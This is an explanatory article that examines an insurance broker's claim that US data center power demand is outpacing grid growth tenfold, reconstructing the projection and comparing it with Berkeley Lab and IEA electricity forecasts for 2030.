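# Howden's warning that power shortages could halt the US AI boom by 2030

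## The Howden report and how electricity is measured

In November 2026 the insurance broker Howden reported that the power going to US data centers had grown about ten times as fast as the country's electricity grid since 2000. Data centers are buildings full of servers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI). TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, published on November 12, presented the finding as a warning that the gap "could bring the AI boom to a grinding halt by 2030".

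Howden is a London-based insurance broker that says it is one of the ten largest in the world. A broker finds and negotiates insurance for its clients, while the insurers carry the risk. On *Data centre insurance*, a page for prospective clients, Howden advertises policies of up to $5 billion for data centers. It also says there that its brokers look after 275 gigawatts of power plants and storage worldwide. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

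Howden had published *Insuring the Data Centre Supercycle* in September, and the trade press covered it mainly as a report about disasters. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) led with storms. Howden had compared the locations of US data centers with federal weather records and found that 20 locations held around 80% of the data center floor space that severe tornadoes and hail had struck in ten years. The article's second topic was war, after Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March. *Capital markets, ILS well-structured to absorb data centre nat cat risks* (Willard, 2026), published the same day, reported Howden's concern that building in disaster zones was straining the capacity of traditional insurers. Power came up indirectly in the September coverage, when Stuart Adam, Howden's head of natural resources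 in the US, said that developers often choose storm-prone sites because they offer electricity and space.

The press reported the power figures two months later. Lisay (2026) covered them in *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold*, published on the trade site Insurance Business on November 12, the same day as TechRadar's article. Fortune published the fullest account, Arshad's (2026) *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, on November 22. It gave growth rates of 19% a year for power to data centers and 2% for grid capacity. It also included an estimate that data centers might need roughly 110 gigawatts from outside the grid by 2030, a level Howden itself considers unlikely.

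These figures are known through the press. Even Arshad's link for the analysis leads to Lisay's article, not to a Howden document. Insurance Business tagged that article "Howden data center supercycle report", which links the figures to the September report, but the tag would fit a follow-up in the same series equally well.

TechRadar also misreported the tenfold figure. Its summary says demand currently exceeds supply tenfold, whereas Howden had compared two growth rates. By Howden's count, data centers took about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025, so they cannot be short of power by a factor of ten. TechRadar did make the collapse conditional on new sources of power failing to come online, and most of the dispute over the warning concerns that condition.

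### Howden's interest and its advice to clients

Howden earns money when data centers and their power plants buy insurance. It sells cover for every stage of a project, from buying land through construction to operation, which it says can make lenders more willing to finance the project. Adam's past clients include the power companies NextEra Energy, Dominion Energy and NRG, though Howden cautions that its staff gained some of their experience at other firms. Howden also uses its research to sell its services, telling clients that its data and modeling can give them an advantage in negotiations.

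A firm in this position gains when clients worry about delays and power failures, but not when construction halts. In February David Flandro of Howden Re, the group's reinsurance arm, said he expected data centers to be among the lines of business that outgrow the wider property and casualty market through 2030 (Musselwhite, 2026, *Interesting to see what happens to demand amid surge in non-traditional lines*). That forecast is hard to reconcile with the industry coming to a halt by the same year. Howden's interest is therefore a reason to read its account of the risks with care, but no particular reason to think it wanted the headline that TechRadar wrote.

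The report's most concrete claim about delay is that power constraints can add as much as 72 months to the time it takes to build a data center. This is a maximum, and Lisay's summary of the finding gives no average. The figure is plausible. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, puts the wait for a grid connection at 36 to 84 months and construction at 12 to 24 months, so a developer with the longest wait and the shortest build would be delayed by 72 months. Marsh, a rival broker, gives similar ranges. The maximum doesn't show how often developers face such waits.

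Howden also told brokers about gaps in insurance. A standard property policy covers lost income only when physical damage has caused the loss. The owner of a data center can claim if a fire destroys its transformer, but usually cannot if the utility cuts the supply during a heat wave and the servers stand idle in an undamaged building. Insurers call the missing cover "non-damage business interruption", a term that Insurance Business also attached to Lisay's article. Wood (2026) covered this problem in *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*, two weeks after the Howden figures appeared, and noted that three financial regulators had given different answers, none of which settled who pays when a facility loses power.

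Operators who build their own power plants become responsible for breakdowns that the utility used to repair, and their plants may depend on a single gas pipeline or turbine manufacturer. Gallagher's *Powering the Data Center Boom*, from another competitor of Howden, warns that a site combining grid supply, its own generators and batteries can suffer cascading failures, in which a fault in one part causes others to fail. Gallagher likewise judges traditional insurance a poor fit for power interruptions. Part of Howden's answer is parametric insurance, which pays a fixed sum when a measured event occurs, even if nothing has broken. Howden's *Data centres*, a page from its French branch, offers it for natural disasters and breaches of the service levels that operators promise their customers.

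The three brokers' agreement that clients need more insurance is weak evidence, because all three sell it. They are more credible on the wording of policies, which they negotiate every day. Howden's projection for the grid is further from its expertise, and checking it requires knowing some technical terms.

### Power, energy and capacity

The gigawatt (GW), one billion watts, measures the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a customer uses it at a given moment. The terawatt-hour (TWh) measures the total amount produced or used over a period. A plant that produces 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year delivers 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh, so dividing a year's terawatt-hours by 8.76 gives the average rate in gigawatts. US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, according to a Department of Energy report that the law firm Jenner & Block cites. That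 is an average of about 20 GW.

Load is the power that customers draw, either at one moment or on average. It rises and falls, and the grid has to meet it at its highest. The load factor is the average load divided by the highest load, or by the capacity that the customer has reserved. For example, the same Department of Energy report projects that data centers could use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 and equates this with 74 to 132 GW of power demand. Dividing the terawatt-hours by 8.76 gives the average load, 37 to 66 GW. The higher range is closer to what the power system must be ready to supply, and dividing the average by it gives a load factor of about 50%.

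Reports often don't specify which of the two their figures measure. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) uses numbers from its unit 451 Research to put the grid power supplied to US data centers in 2025 at 64.4 GW. If that were an average, data centers would have used 564 TWh that year, more than three times the 2023 total. The figure makes more sense as peak demand or reserved capacity, and it also includes cryptocurrency mining sites.

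Grid capacity is the most that all the power plants connected to the grid could produce at once. If Howden's 5% refers to 64.4 GW, the implied total is about 1,290 GW, which is close to the actual capacity of the US generating fleet. Howden used 451 Research data in its September report, so the match may not be a coincidence.

No grid can count on all of that capacity. Solar panels produce nothing on a winter evening, the wind drops, and some gas plants are always out for repair. Firm capacity is the part that operators can rely on when demand is highest. A new solar farm adds its full output to grid capacity but much less to firm capacity, so the two can grow at quite different speeds. Firm capacity matters for data centers because they run day and night. The US Department of Energy's *Clean Energy Resources to Meet Data Center Electricity Demand* lists solar, onshore wind and batteries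 among the sources that developers can expand fastest. It also states that data centers need firm power, and identifies newer technologies such as advanced geothermal and nuclear plants as ways to supply it.

Planners keep more firm capacity than the highest expected load requires. The reserve margin is this extra capacity as a percentage of that load. A region with 120 GW of firm capacity and a highest expected load of 100 GW has a reserve margin of 20%. If new data centers add 5 GW to the peak and nobody builds a plant, the margin falls to about 14%. The region still has electricity to spare in nearly every hour of the year, and the risk of a shortage is confined to the few hours when demand is highest. Flexible load, meaning demand that customers can cut or move for some hours when the grid is short, is valuable because it can reduce demand in those hours.

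### Grid connection and on-site power

Before a data center of several hundred megawatts (thousandths of a gigawatt) can draw power, the utility must study how the new load would affect its lines and substations, approve the load, and often build new equipment. This process is called grid connection. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune that it is slow because thousands of parts must work together and because utilities lost the habit of building during about 25 years of nearly flat demand.

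The first effect of a power shortage is more likely to be delays for new data centers than blackouts. Utilities generally do not connect customers they cannot serve reliably, Gramlich told Fortune (2026) in September. New data centers therefore wait years for a connection or accept a provisional one, which lets the utility interrupt their supply when the grid is under strain. Those already running keep their service. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes these interruptible connections, which it calls non-firm, as one way regulators can shorten the wait.

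Developers can also avoid the queue by using on-site power, which comes from plants at or near the data center and does not pass through the public grid. The industry also calls this "behind-the-meter" power because it never crosses the meter that measures what the utility sells. According to the law firm Linklaters, a developer usually builds or refits a generator on the data center's land or next door, sometimes with batteries. Some sites use only these plants, while others combine them with a grid supply. BloombergNEF says many developers see their gas plants as temporary until they get a grid connection, but it doubts that they will switch them off afterwards. A comparison of data center demand with grid capacity omits on-site supply, so it can show a shortfall that a developer has already covered.

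### Requested, contracted and actual power

A data center's size in megawatts (MW) depends on whether one counts the power requested, contracted or used. Suppose a developer asks three utilities for 100 MW each, 300 MW in total, but plans to build only where power is available first. The developer then signs a contract with one utility for 100 MW. Once running, the site draws 70 MW on the hottest afternoon of the year and 50 MW on average. Its load factor is 71% measured against its own peak, or 50% measured against its contract, and the requests totaled six times its average load.

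Duplicate requests of this kind are common. McKinsey's *Powering AI* reports that early-stage developers also inflate the total by seeking connection rights in order to sell their projects to richer companies. As a result, developers have announced, applied for or started to build far more than they will finish. McKinsey found that requests for large grid connections came to nine times the new demand it expects by 2030 if current momentum continues, and that contracted and high-confidence projects alone came to about double that demand. Utilities seem to expect a larger share of requests to go ahead. When Capgemini (2026) surveyed electricity executives, two thirds thought that about a fifth of data center requests never materialize. Some of the disagreement is about dates, since a project that misses 2030 may open in 2033, but a difference this large also suggests that nobody yet knows how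 many of the requests are real.

A contract is better evidence of demand than a request because it costs the customer money. Utilities increasingly ask for deposits and for "take-or-pay" terms, which require the customer to pay for the agreed power even if it uses less. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) recommends both. It cites a public power agency in Washington State that overestimated demand and in 1983 could not repay $2.25 billion, the largest public bond failure in US history.

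Even when an operator has paid for all the power in its contract, it usually uses less, because operators install servers in stages, keep a margin for breakdowns and seldom run every machine at full load. Gyzen (2026), in *AI data center energy demand*, imagines an operator that has paid for 50 MW under contract for many years and wants to convert an old data center to AI. The utility counts all 50 MW as committed, however much the old servers drew.

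Forecasts of new data centers may also count either the power used by the servers alone, called "IT load", or the power used by the whole site, including cooling and other equipment. In McKinsey's scenario for 2030, 84 GW of new IT load requires about 120 GW of total power, so a forecast of total power can be about 43% higher than a forecast of IT load for the same data centers.

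## Howden's projection from past growth

Howden projected to 2030 using the annual growth rates since 2000, which were 19% for power to data centers and 2% for grid capacity. According to Arshad, the firm estimated that if current growth rates continued and data centers still took only about 5% of the grid, as in 2025, they would need to get up to 58% of their power from other sources in 2030. Howden itself considers that amount, roughly 110 GW, unlikely.

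Over 25 years, growth of 19% a year multiplies a quantity by about 77, and growth of 2% a year by about 1.6. If data centers drew 64.4 GW in 2025, the 451 Research estimate that fits Howden's 5%, they would have drawn only about 0.8 GW in 2000, or about 0.1% of grid capacity. The 0.8 GW figure can be checked against records of the computer equipment in use then.

### A reconstruction of the calculation

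Arshad gives Howden's results but not the calculation behind them. The calculation here is reconstructed from the published figures and produces similar but not identical results.

Suppose the grid had 100 units of capacity in 2025 and data centers took 5 of them. If their demand grows 19% a year, they will need 11.9 units in 2030. If the grid grows 2% a year, it will reach 110.4 units, and a 5% share of that is 5.5 units. The other 6.4 units, about 54% of what data centers need, must come from outside the grid.

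With g for the yearly growth of demand and s for the yearly growth of the grid, the same calculation is:

Fraction needed from outside the grid = 1 − ((1 + s) / (1 + g))⁵

The formula does not include the 5% of the grid that data centers use today, so their starting share does not affect the result. If they started with 1% or 20% of the grid and that share could not rise, they would still need 54% of their power from elsewhere. The result depends on the two growth rates and on the decision to hold the share constant.

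Howden's figure is 58%, and rounding can't explain the difference. Even if demand grew by 19.5% a year and the grid by 1.5%, the formula would give only 56%. To reach 58% with the grid growing by 2% a year, demand has to grow by about 21% a year. Arshad refers to "current growth rates", so Howden may have used a recent rate instead of the average since 2000. 451 Research forecast that the grid power going to data centers would rise by 22% in 2025 (S&P Global, 2025), which would give 59%. Alternatively, Howden's figure may be a worst case in which demand grows by 19% a year and the grid doesn't grow at all. That would give 58% and explain the words "up to".

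If 110 GW is 58% of the power that data centers need in 2030, they need about 190 GW in total, and the grid supplies the other 80 GW. Assuming 2% annual growth, data centers needed about 72 GW in 2025, and the figure for the whole grid was about 1,440 GW. Both are about 12% higher than the 64.4 GW and 1,290 GW that follow from 451 Research's estimate. Howden may have counted more kinds of data center, since the 451 Research forecast covers only hyperscale sites (very large ones run by companies such as Amazon and Google), leased sites and cryptocurrency mines. The worst case with no grid growth fits 451 Research's estimate less well, because data centers would already have needed 80 GW in 2025.

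The table shows how the result changes with the growth of demand. It starts from 72 GW in 2025 and assumes the grid grows by 2% a year. The last column gives the share of grid capacity that data centers would take in 2030 if they drew all their power from the grid.

| Yearly growth of demand | Demand in 2030 | Needed from outside the grid at a 5% share | Share of grid capacity if the grid supplies everything |
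|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 116 GW | 36 GW (31%) | 7.3% |
| 15% | 145 GW | 65 GW (45%) | 9.1% |
| 19% | 172 GW | 92 GW (54%) | 10.8% |
| 21.3% | 189 GW | 110 GW (58%) | 11.9% |

At 10% growth, data centers would need only about a third of Howden's 110 GW from outside the grid. Most published forecasts are closer to the middle of the table. S&P Global Energy's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* puts US data center electricity use at 366 TWh in 2025 and 728 TWh in 2030, or growth of about 15% a year. 451 Research's 2025 forecast, measured in gigawatts of grid power, implies about 17% a year. In a June blog post, S&P Global (2026) expected data center capacity to more than double between 2026 and 2030, which requires at least 19% a year. All three forecasts come from the same group of companies, whose data Howden also used in its September report, so their rough agreement with Howden is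 not independent support.

The grid's growth rate matters much less. If the grid grew by 4% a year instead of 2%, the fraction needed from outside would fall only from 54% to 49%, because data centers receive a constant 5% of whatever capacity utilities add.

### Where the "halt" comes from

A halt follows from these figures only if data centers stay at 5% of the grid and build no power plants of their own. In that case they could grow only as fast as the grid, by 2% a year, after growing by 19% a year for a quarter of a century. They could go from 72 GW in 2025 to about 80 GW in 2030, an increase of 7 or 8 GW. By comparison, 451 Research expected their grid supply to increase by 11.3 GW in 2025 alone.

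TechRadar's condition, that new sources of power fail to come online, is much the same. Even if it held, only new construction would stop. The owners of existing data centers could still replace old servers with ones that do more computing per watt. The halt would be a serious setback for companies that plan to spend trillions of dollars on new sites, but AI services would keep running and could keep improving.

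Data centers could also keep growing with less than 110 GW of on-site power. Suppose they keep to 5% of the grid, which gives them 80 GW, and developers build only 55 GW on site, half of the 110 GW. Data centers would then have about 135 GW in 2030, nearly twice as much as in 2025, after growing about 13% a year. With a quarter of the 110 GW, they could still grow about 8% a year. Howden's doubt about 110 GW is a reason to expect slower growth than in the past, but a halt would require on-site power to fail almost completely. Cleanview, which tracks planned data centers, has identified 59 that would generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW, though many such plans may never lead to a power plant.

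### The constant share

The weakest part of the projection is the assumption that data centers will still take 5% of the grid in 2030. Their share depends on which customers utilities connect, how much those customers use and how many power plants companies build, and no physical limit keeps it at 5%. If data centers built no on-site power and the grid supplied everything they wanted, their share would rise to about 11% with demand growth of 19%, or about 12% in the case that leads to Howden's 58%.

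The assumption also conflicts with Howden's own growth rates. If data centers' power use grew by 19% a year and the grid by 2%, their share of the grid grew by about 17% a year, from about 0.1% in 2000 to 5% in 2025. Howden extended both growth rates to 2030 but assumed the share would stop rising, although the same rates had made it rise for 25 years.

Decarbonisation Technology (2026), a trade magazine, reproduces a Department of Energy chart that shows a similar rise in data centers' share of US electricity use. The share was 1.9% in 2018 and 4.4% in 2023, and the department projects 6.7% to 12% for 2028. These are shares of the electricity used in a year, while Howden's figures are shares of grid capacity, but the rates of growth are comparable. The share of electricity used grew by a factor of 2.3 from 2018 to 2023, and a rise from 5% to 12% of capacity between 2025 and 2030 would be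 growth by a factor of 2.4.

In gigawatts, however, the new increase would be much larger. Data centers used 176 TWh in 2023. If total US consumption was about the same in 2018 as in 2023, data centers' use rose by about 100 TWh over those five years, which is an increase of 11 GW in average demand. In the case that leads to 110 GW, their demand rises by about 117 GW from 2025 to 2030. At a load factor of 50%, their average demand would rise by nearly 60 GW, more than five times the earlier increase.

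A better measure of the difficulty is the share of new grid capacity that data centers would take. A grid of 1,440 GW that grows by 2% a year gains about 150 GW in five years. If data centers relied on the grid alone, they would need about 100 GW of this with demand growth of 19% a year, and about 117 GW in the case that leads to 58%, or between two thirds and four fifths of the new capacity. If their share of the grid stayed at 5%, they would get 7 or 8 GW, leaving more than 140 GW for other customers.

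Both extremes are hard to believe. Factories, homes and electric cars will need some of the new capacity, and not all of it will be firm, so data centers are unlikely to get four fifths of it. But utilities have little reason to leave most of it to customers whose demand is growing slowly while data center developers offer to pay for it. Any outcome between the two extremes reduces the need for on-site power considerably. In 2030, each additional percentage point of the grid would give data centers about 16 GW. If they took 8% of the grid instead of 5%, the amount they needed from outside the grid would fall from 110 GW to about 62 GW.

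The 2025 forecast from 451 Research also implies a rising share. According to S&P Global, it put data centers' need for grid power in 2030 at 134.4 GW, compared with the 80 GW that the grid would supply in Howden's projection. The forecast doesn't show that utilities can deliver that much, but it shows that 451 Research, whose data Howden uses, expects data centers to need more than 5%.

There is a reasonable case for assuming a constant share, because it shows how much power data centers would have to find elsewhere to burden other customers no more than they do now. That is useful to a regulator who wants to protect households, or to a broker whose clients are considering building their own plants. Governments could also make the constant share an actual limit by restricting grid supply, and Arshad reports that some states now require data centers to bring their own power. Such a limit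 would be a political decision, and developers could comply by building power plants.

### The meaning of "ten times"

The tenfold figure comes from dividing demand's 19% growth rate by the grid's 2%, which gives 9.5. Lisay's headline, in which demand is "outpacing the grid tenfold", is accurate because it compares growth rates. TechRadar mistakenly describes a tenfold shortage, which would mean that data centers needed about 640 GW in 2025, half the combined capacity of all power plants on the US grid.

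A ratio of growth rates can also mislead about the quantities involved, because the grid is about 20 times as large as the data centers' part of it. At Howden's rates, data centers were growing almost ten times as fast as the grid in percentage terms in 2025, but the grid was gaining about twice as many gigawatts a year. Growth of 19% on the data centers' 64.4 GW is about 12 GW a year, while growth of 2% on the grid's 1,290 GW is about 26 GW.

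The ratio is also very sensitive to the smaller of the two rates. If the grid had grown by 1% a year instead of 2%, the headline ratio would have doubled from 9.5 to 19, but the fraction of power that data centers need from outside the grid in 2030 would have risen only from 54% to 56%.

Comparing growth in gigawatts gives a more useful warning. If both growth rates continued and the grid supplied all the power, data centers would take about 10.5% of the grid in about 2030. Beyond that level, they would need more new capacity each year than the whole country was adding, even if no other customer's demand grew. This is a real problem for anyone who expects the grid alone to supply the AI boom, but it is very different from a tenfold shortage today.

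### Whether Howden forecast a halt

The word "halt" comes from TechRadar's headline. Arshad, who gives the most detailed account of Howden's figures, does not say the firm forecast a halt. Lisay's headline and summary, which cover delays, on-site generation and insurance, do not mention one either. Arshad attributes a narrower judgment to Howden, that data centers are unlikely to obtain 110 GW from outside the grid by 2030.

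Howden's calculation doesn't show that the boom will halt, though a journalist could easily infer that from it. Howden assumed a constant 5% share of grid power for data centers only to make the calculation. It doubts that they can find 110 GW elsewhere, but they could still find a smaller amount, such as 50 GW, without contradicting that doubt. Howden also warns its clients about the risks of running on-site power, which it would have little reason to do if it expected such power to fail altogether. According to TechRadar's own headline, AI companies are "funneling millions into gas turbine generators and modular nuclear reactors", the new sources of power whose absence would cause the collapse.

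Most likely, Howden described a growing gap and its consequences for insurance, and TechRadar reported the gap as a halt. The year 2030 is only where Howden's projection ends, and nothing in its published figures shows growth stopping then.

### What past growth cannot show

A projection from past growth assumes that the conditions behind the old rates will continue, which is doubtful for the grid. Decarbonisation Technology cites figures from the US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, showing that total electricity demand grew 2.0% a year from 1990 to 2005, 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2020, and 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2026. Combining these rates gives average growth of roughly 0.8% a year since 2000, less than half the 2% a year at which Howden found that capacity had grown. Utilities had few new customers to build for during most of that period, so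 the 2% reflects how much companies chose to build in those conditions and doesn't measure how much they could have built with customers waiting.

This does not prove that the grid can now grow much faster. Gramlich says utilities lost the habit of building during those years, and they may take a long time to recover it. Firm capacity may also have grown more slowly than total capacity, especially if older plants that ran on demand have closed. In that case, 2% would be too optimistic for the power that data centers can rely on. An average growth rate can't settle how fast the grid can grow. That requires studies of the power plants and lines that companies can build.

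The 19% has a similar weakness. Howden measured only the power that data centers received. If a developer wanted 100 MW and the utility could supply only 60 MW, the record shows 60 MW. The past rate therefore can't show how much demand went unmet or how much there will be in 2030. It does show that the power system kept up with very rapid growth for 25 years, though for most of that time data centers used so little power that even doubling it required few new plants.

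The two rates also cannot both continue for very long. If data centers took all their power from the grid and the rates never changed, they would use the country's entire generating capacity before 2045. One of the rates has to change well before then. Data centers may grow more slowly, the grid may grow faster, or operators may generate more of their own power. The projection does not show which will happen, or whether the change will be gradual or sudden.

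Howden's projection leaves out prices and delays, which will influence the outcome. When power is scarce, developers move to where it is easier to get, buy generators, agree to interruptions in supply, or cancel the projects that would have earned least. Utilities and power companies build more because customers will pay more. Each reaction narrows the gap between demand and supply, at a cost. In Howden's calculation, demand grows at the same rate whether electricity is cheap or unobtainable, so the 2030 gap shows how much adjustment would be necessary and is a poor guide to the size of the actual shortage.

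Local conditions can also differ widely from the national totals. Arshad notes that Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and that Virginia sells 59% of its electricity to commercial customers. That category also includes offices and shops, so the data centers' own share is unclear from this figure. Spare capacity elsewhere in the country helps a site in Virginia only if power lines can carry the electricity there. Data centers could run short of power in one region while using well under 12% of the national grid's power, and they could expand in other regions even if Virginia had no room for more.

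Finally, the average rate combines different causes of growth. The electricity that data centers use depends on how many servers companies install, how much power each server draws, how heavily it is used and how much energy cooling takes. A company can double its computing with little extra electricity if new machines are efficient enough, or use far more electricity in the same number of buildings if it fills them with AI chips. Many combinations of these changes could have produced average growth of 19% a year since 2000, and each would lead to a different forecast for 2030.

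## Models of electricity use built from equipment

Researchers can also estimate data centers' electricity use by counting the machines inside them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government-funded research center, does this for the United States, and produced the estimate of 176 TWh for 2023 that the Department of Energy gives. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, uses a similar method for the whole world. These models separate the causes of growth that Howden combines in one average rate.

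### From shipments to terawatt-hours

In the newest edition of the laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, published in June, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) start with market researchers' data on how many servers and AI chips manufacturers ship each year. They work out how many machines are in service, assuming that a server with AI chips lasts five years on average. They multiply the number of servers of each type by its average power draw and by the hours in a year, then add storage and networking equipment. Finally, they multiply the total by the power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.4 means that cooling and electrical losses add 40%.

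A server's average power depends on its utilization, the computing it does over a year as a fraction of the most it could do:

Average power = (working power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

If an AI server draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle, it averages 6.8 kilowatts at 80% utilization, the rate Smith and colleagues assume for servers that train AI models. For inference, the work of answering users' requests, they assume 20% utilization in 2030, because operators must install enough servers for the busiest hours. The same server would then average 3.2 kilowatts and use about 28 megawatt-hours a year, or 32 with cooling at a modern AI site. A million of them would use 32 terawatt-hours a year, a sixth of what all US data centers used in 2024.

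Shipment data avoid the problem of duplicate requests to utilities, since a manufacturer ships each chip only once. Carter, King and colleagues (2026) say in *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, that forecasts based on connection requests are too high.

However, the method has a serious limitation for judging a power shortage. Smith and colleagues forecast how much electricity the planned equipment would use if operators could plug it all in. They leave out any future change in the availability of grid power, so a chip waiting in a warehouse for a grid connection counts as if it were running.

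### Testing the 19% growth rate

The laboratory's estimates go back far enough to test Howden's figure of 19% annual growth since 2000. A 2007 report to Congress that its researchers prepared for the Environmental Protection Agency put data center use at about 28 TWh in 2000 and 61 TWh in 2006. Berkeley Lab (2025) gives 58 TWh for 2014, and Smith and colleagues give 192 TWh for 2024.

| Period | Electricity use at start and end | Average yearly growth |
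|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | 28 to 61 TWh | 14% |
| 2006–2014 | 61 to 58 TWh | slightly below zero |
| 2014–2024 | 58 to 192 TWh | 13% |
| 2000–2024 | 28 to 192 TWh | 8% |

Data center consumption therefore grew by about 8% a year, less than half of Howden's 19%. At Howden's rate, it would have risen from 28 TWh to about 2,200 TWh in 2025, more than half of all the electricity used in the country.

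All of these figures come from models, and the laboratory revises them. Its new edition implies about 168 TWh for 2023, down from 176, mainly because manufacturers had shipped fewer AI chips than it first estimated. But errors of this size can't explain the gap. Even if the true figure for 2000 were 14 TWh instead of 28, growth to 2024 would have averaged less than 12% a year.

Part of the gap arises because Howden compared power with grid capacity, while the laboratory estimates annual energy use. The 28 TWh used in 2000 is an average load of 3.2 GW, which would have required about 6.4 GW of data center capacity at a load factor of 50%. Growth from 6.4 GW to the 64.4 GW that 451 Research estimated for 2025 is just under 10% a year, so measuring capacity instead of energy adds only a percentage point or two to the annual growth rate.

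The starting point matters more, because Howden's rate implies that data centers drew about 0.8 GW in 2000, an eighth of the capacity estimated from the equipment in use. Howden most likely counted fewer kinds of data center. Many companies in 2000 kept their servers in their own buildings. The report to Congress included those servers, even those in office closets. 451 Research leaves them out, and few sites of the kinds it does count existed then. When a company moves its servers to a leased building, a count of leased sites rises by the full amount, although the country may use no more electricity. If Howden's figures have this narrower scope, the 19% growth rate could be correct for large commercial sites and still greatly overstate the growth that the power system had to serve.

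The long-term average also hides the years when consumption stopped growing. Data centers used slightly less electricity in 2014 than in 2006, even though the internet expanded enormously in between. Operators learned to run many programs on one server, which let them switch off machines that had mostly sat idle. They also moved work to large sites with far more efficient cooling, and each generation of chips did more computing per watt.

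The report to Congress projected that consumption would exceed 100 TWh by 2011 if then-current trends continued, but in 2014 it was still below 60 TWh. Any forecast based on recent growth can be wrong in the same way, including one that starts from equipment.

Growth has since accelerated again. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 14% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, and project increases of 22% for 2025 and 29% for 2026. Howden's 19% is much too high for consumption since 2000, but lower than the laboratory's forecast for the next few years.

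### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

The range of 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, or up to 12% of US electricity, comes from the laboratory's previous edition, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). Smith and colleagues now expect 464 TWh, near the middle of that range and a little under 10% of the total US electricity use assumed in the 2024 edition.

For 2030 they expect 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity. They also changed their assumptions one at a time, and then combined all the low values and all the high values:

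| Assumption for 2030 | Electricity use | Share of US total |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 649 TWh | 11.8% |
| 15% fewer AI chips installed | 578 TWh | 10.5% |
| 15% more custom AI chips installed | 664 TWh | 12.1% |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | 10.7% |
| Inference servers busier and drawing more power when idle | 782 TWh | 14.2% |
| All low values together | 521 TWh | 9.5% |
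| All high values together | 843 TWh | 15.3% |

The percentages depend on a forecast for the rest of the economy from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. The forecast implies that all other customers will use 24% more electricity in 2030 than in 2024, and that data centers will cause a third of total growth. If other customers' use grew by only 1% a year, the same 649 TWh would be nearly 14% of the total. A high share can therefore result from slow growth in other customers' use as well as from fast growth in data centers' use.

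Smith and colleagues calculate that data centers would need 148 GW of connection capacity in 2030 at a load factor of 50%, well below the roughly 190 GW implied by Howden's figures. Their total is lower because it starts from the laboratory's estimate for 2025, which converts to only about 53 GW. The laboratory's growth rate from 2025 to 2030 is higher than Howden's, at nearly 23% a year. At that rate, the formula reconstructed from Howden's projection implies that data centers would need 60% of their power, or about 89 GW, from outside the grid if their share of the grid stayed constant, compared with Howden's 110 GW.

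The equipment model therefore supports much of Howden's demand forecast, even though it contradicts the growth rate behind it. It does not support the constant share. Carter and colleagues expect data centers to take 10% to 14% of US generation in 2030. In their higher case, existing gas and coal plants would meet most of the extra demand by running for more hours. Electricity use can rise this way without any increase in grid capacity, so Howden's comparison with capacity cannot show it.

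### The IEA's outlook

The IEA published its *World Energy Outlook 2026* on November 19, a week after the first articles on Howden's power figures. The agency expects data centers worldwide to use about 1,000 TWh by the end of the decade, twice the current level, according to TechCentral.ie's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes this figure to the Stated Policies Scenario, the agency's projection of where existing and planned government policies would lead. Doubling in five years requires growth of about 15% a year.

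The agency also counted 93 large "AI factories", data centers designed specifically for AI. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports their projected capacity as around 50 GW, an average of about 540 MW each. This figure comes from a world outlook, so it should not be taken as a US total. At 50 GW and a load factor of 50%, the sites would use about 219 TWh a year.

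Many such sites already exist. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reported in the spring that the capacity of AI factories had more than tripled in 18 months. The figure comes from satellite tracking, which does not depend on chip sales or developers' announcements. Capacity was therefore more than doubling each year while developers were already complaining about the wait for power.

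The IEA sees power as a constraint. TechCentral.ie reports its warning that AI hardware is straining grids and disrupting the supply of equipment. Udinmwen (2026) also covered the outlook for TechRadar, in *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*, and described a strain on grids. Twelve days earlier, the same site had raised the prospect of a halt to the AI boom.

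In June, the IEA explained in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) that its central outlook to 2030 had stayed close to its 2025 outlook, despite surging investment, because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains. The 2025 outlook projected that US data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030, a third less than the laboratory's new estimate of 649 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about chip shipments, since the two methods are otherwise similar. But the IEA's explanation suggests that its lower figure may also be closer to what operators can connect.

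Even the lower figure implies rapid growth rather than a halt. US data centers' electricity use would have to grow by more than 14% a year to go from 192 TWh in 2024 to 430 TWh in 2030, faster than it grew in the previous decade.

### Uncertain chips and uncertain use

Chip shipments are the least certain input to these forecasts. Manufacturers' orders extend only six months to two years ahead, and analysts often estimate the number of chips from sales revenue and assumed prices. Analysts have cut their forecasts of shipments in 2030 by as much as half while raising their forecasts of revenue, because manufacturers are selling fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips. A forecaster who counted chips without adjusting for their size would have wrongly concluded that demand was falling sharply.

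Smith and colleagues deal with this by expressing future shipments as equivalents of one current Nvidia chip, the B300. Analysts told them that the supply of silicon limits the market, so total production should be about the same whether manufacturers make many small chips or fewer large ones. A chip shortage may therefore slow the growth of data centers before the power shortages Howden warns about do.

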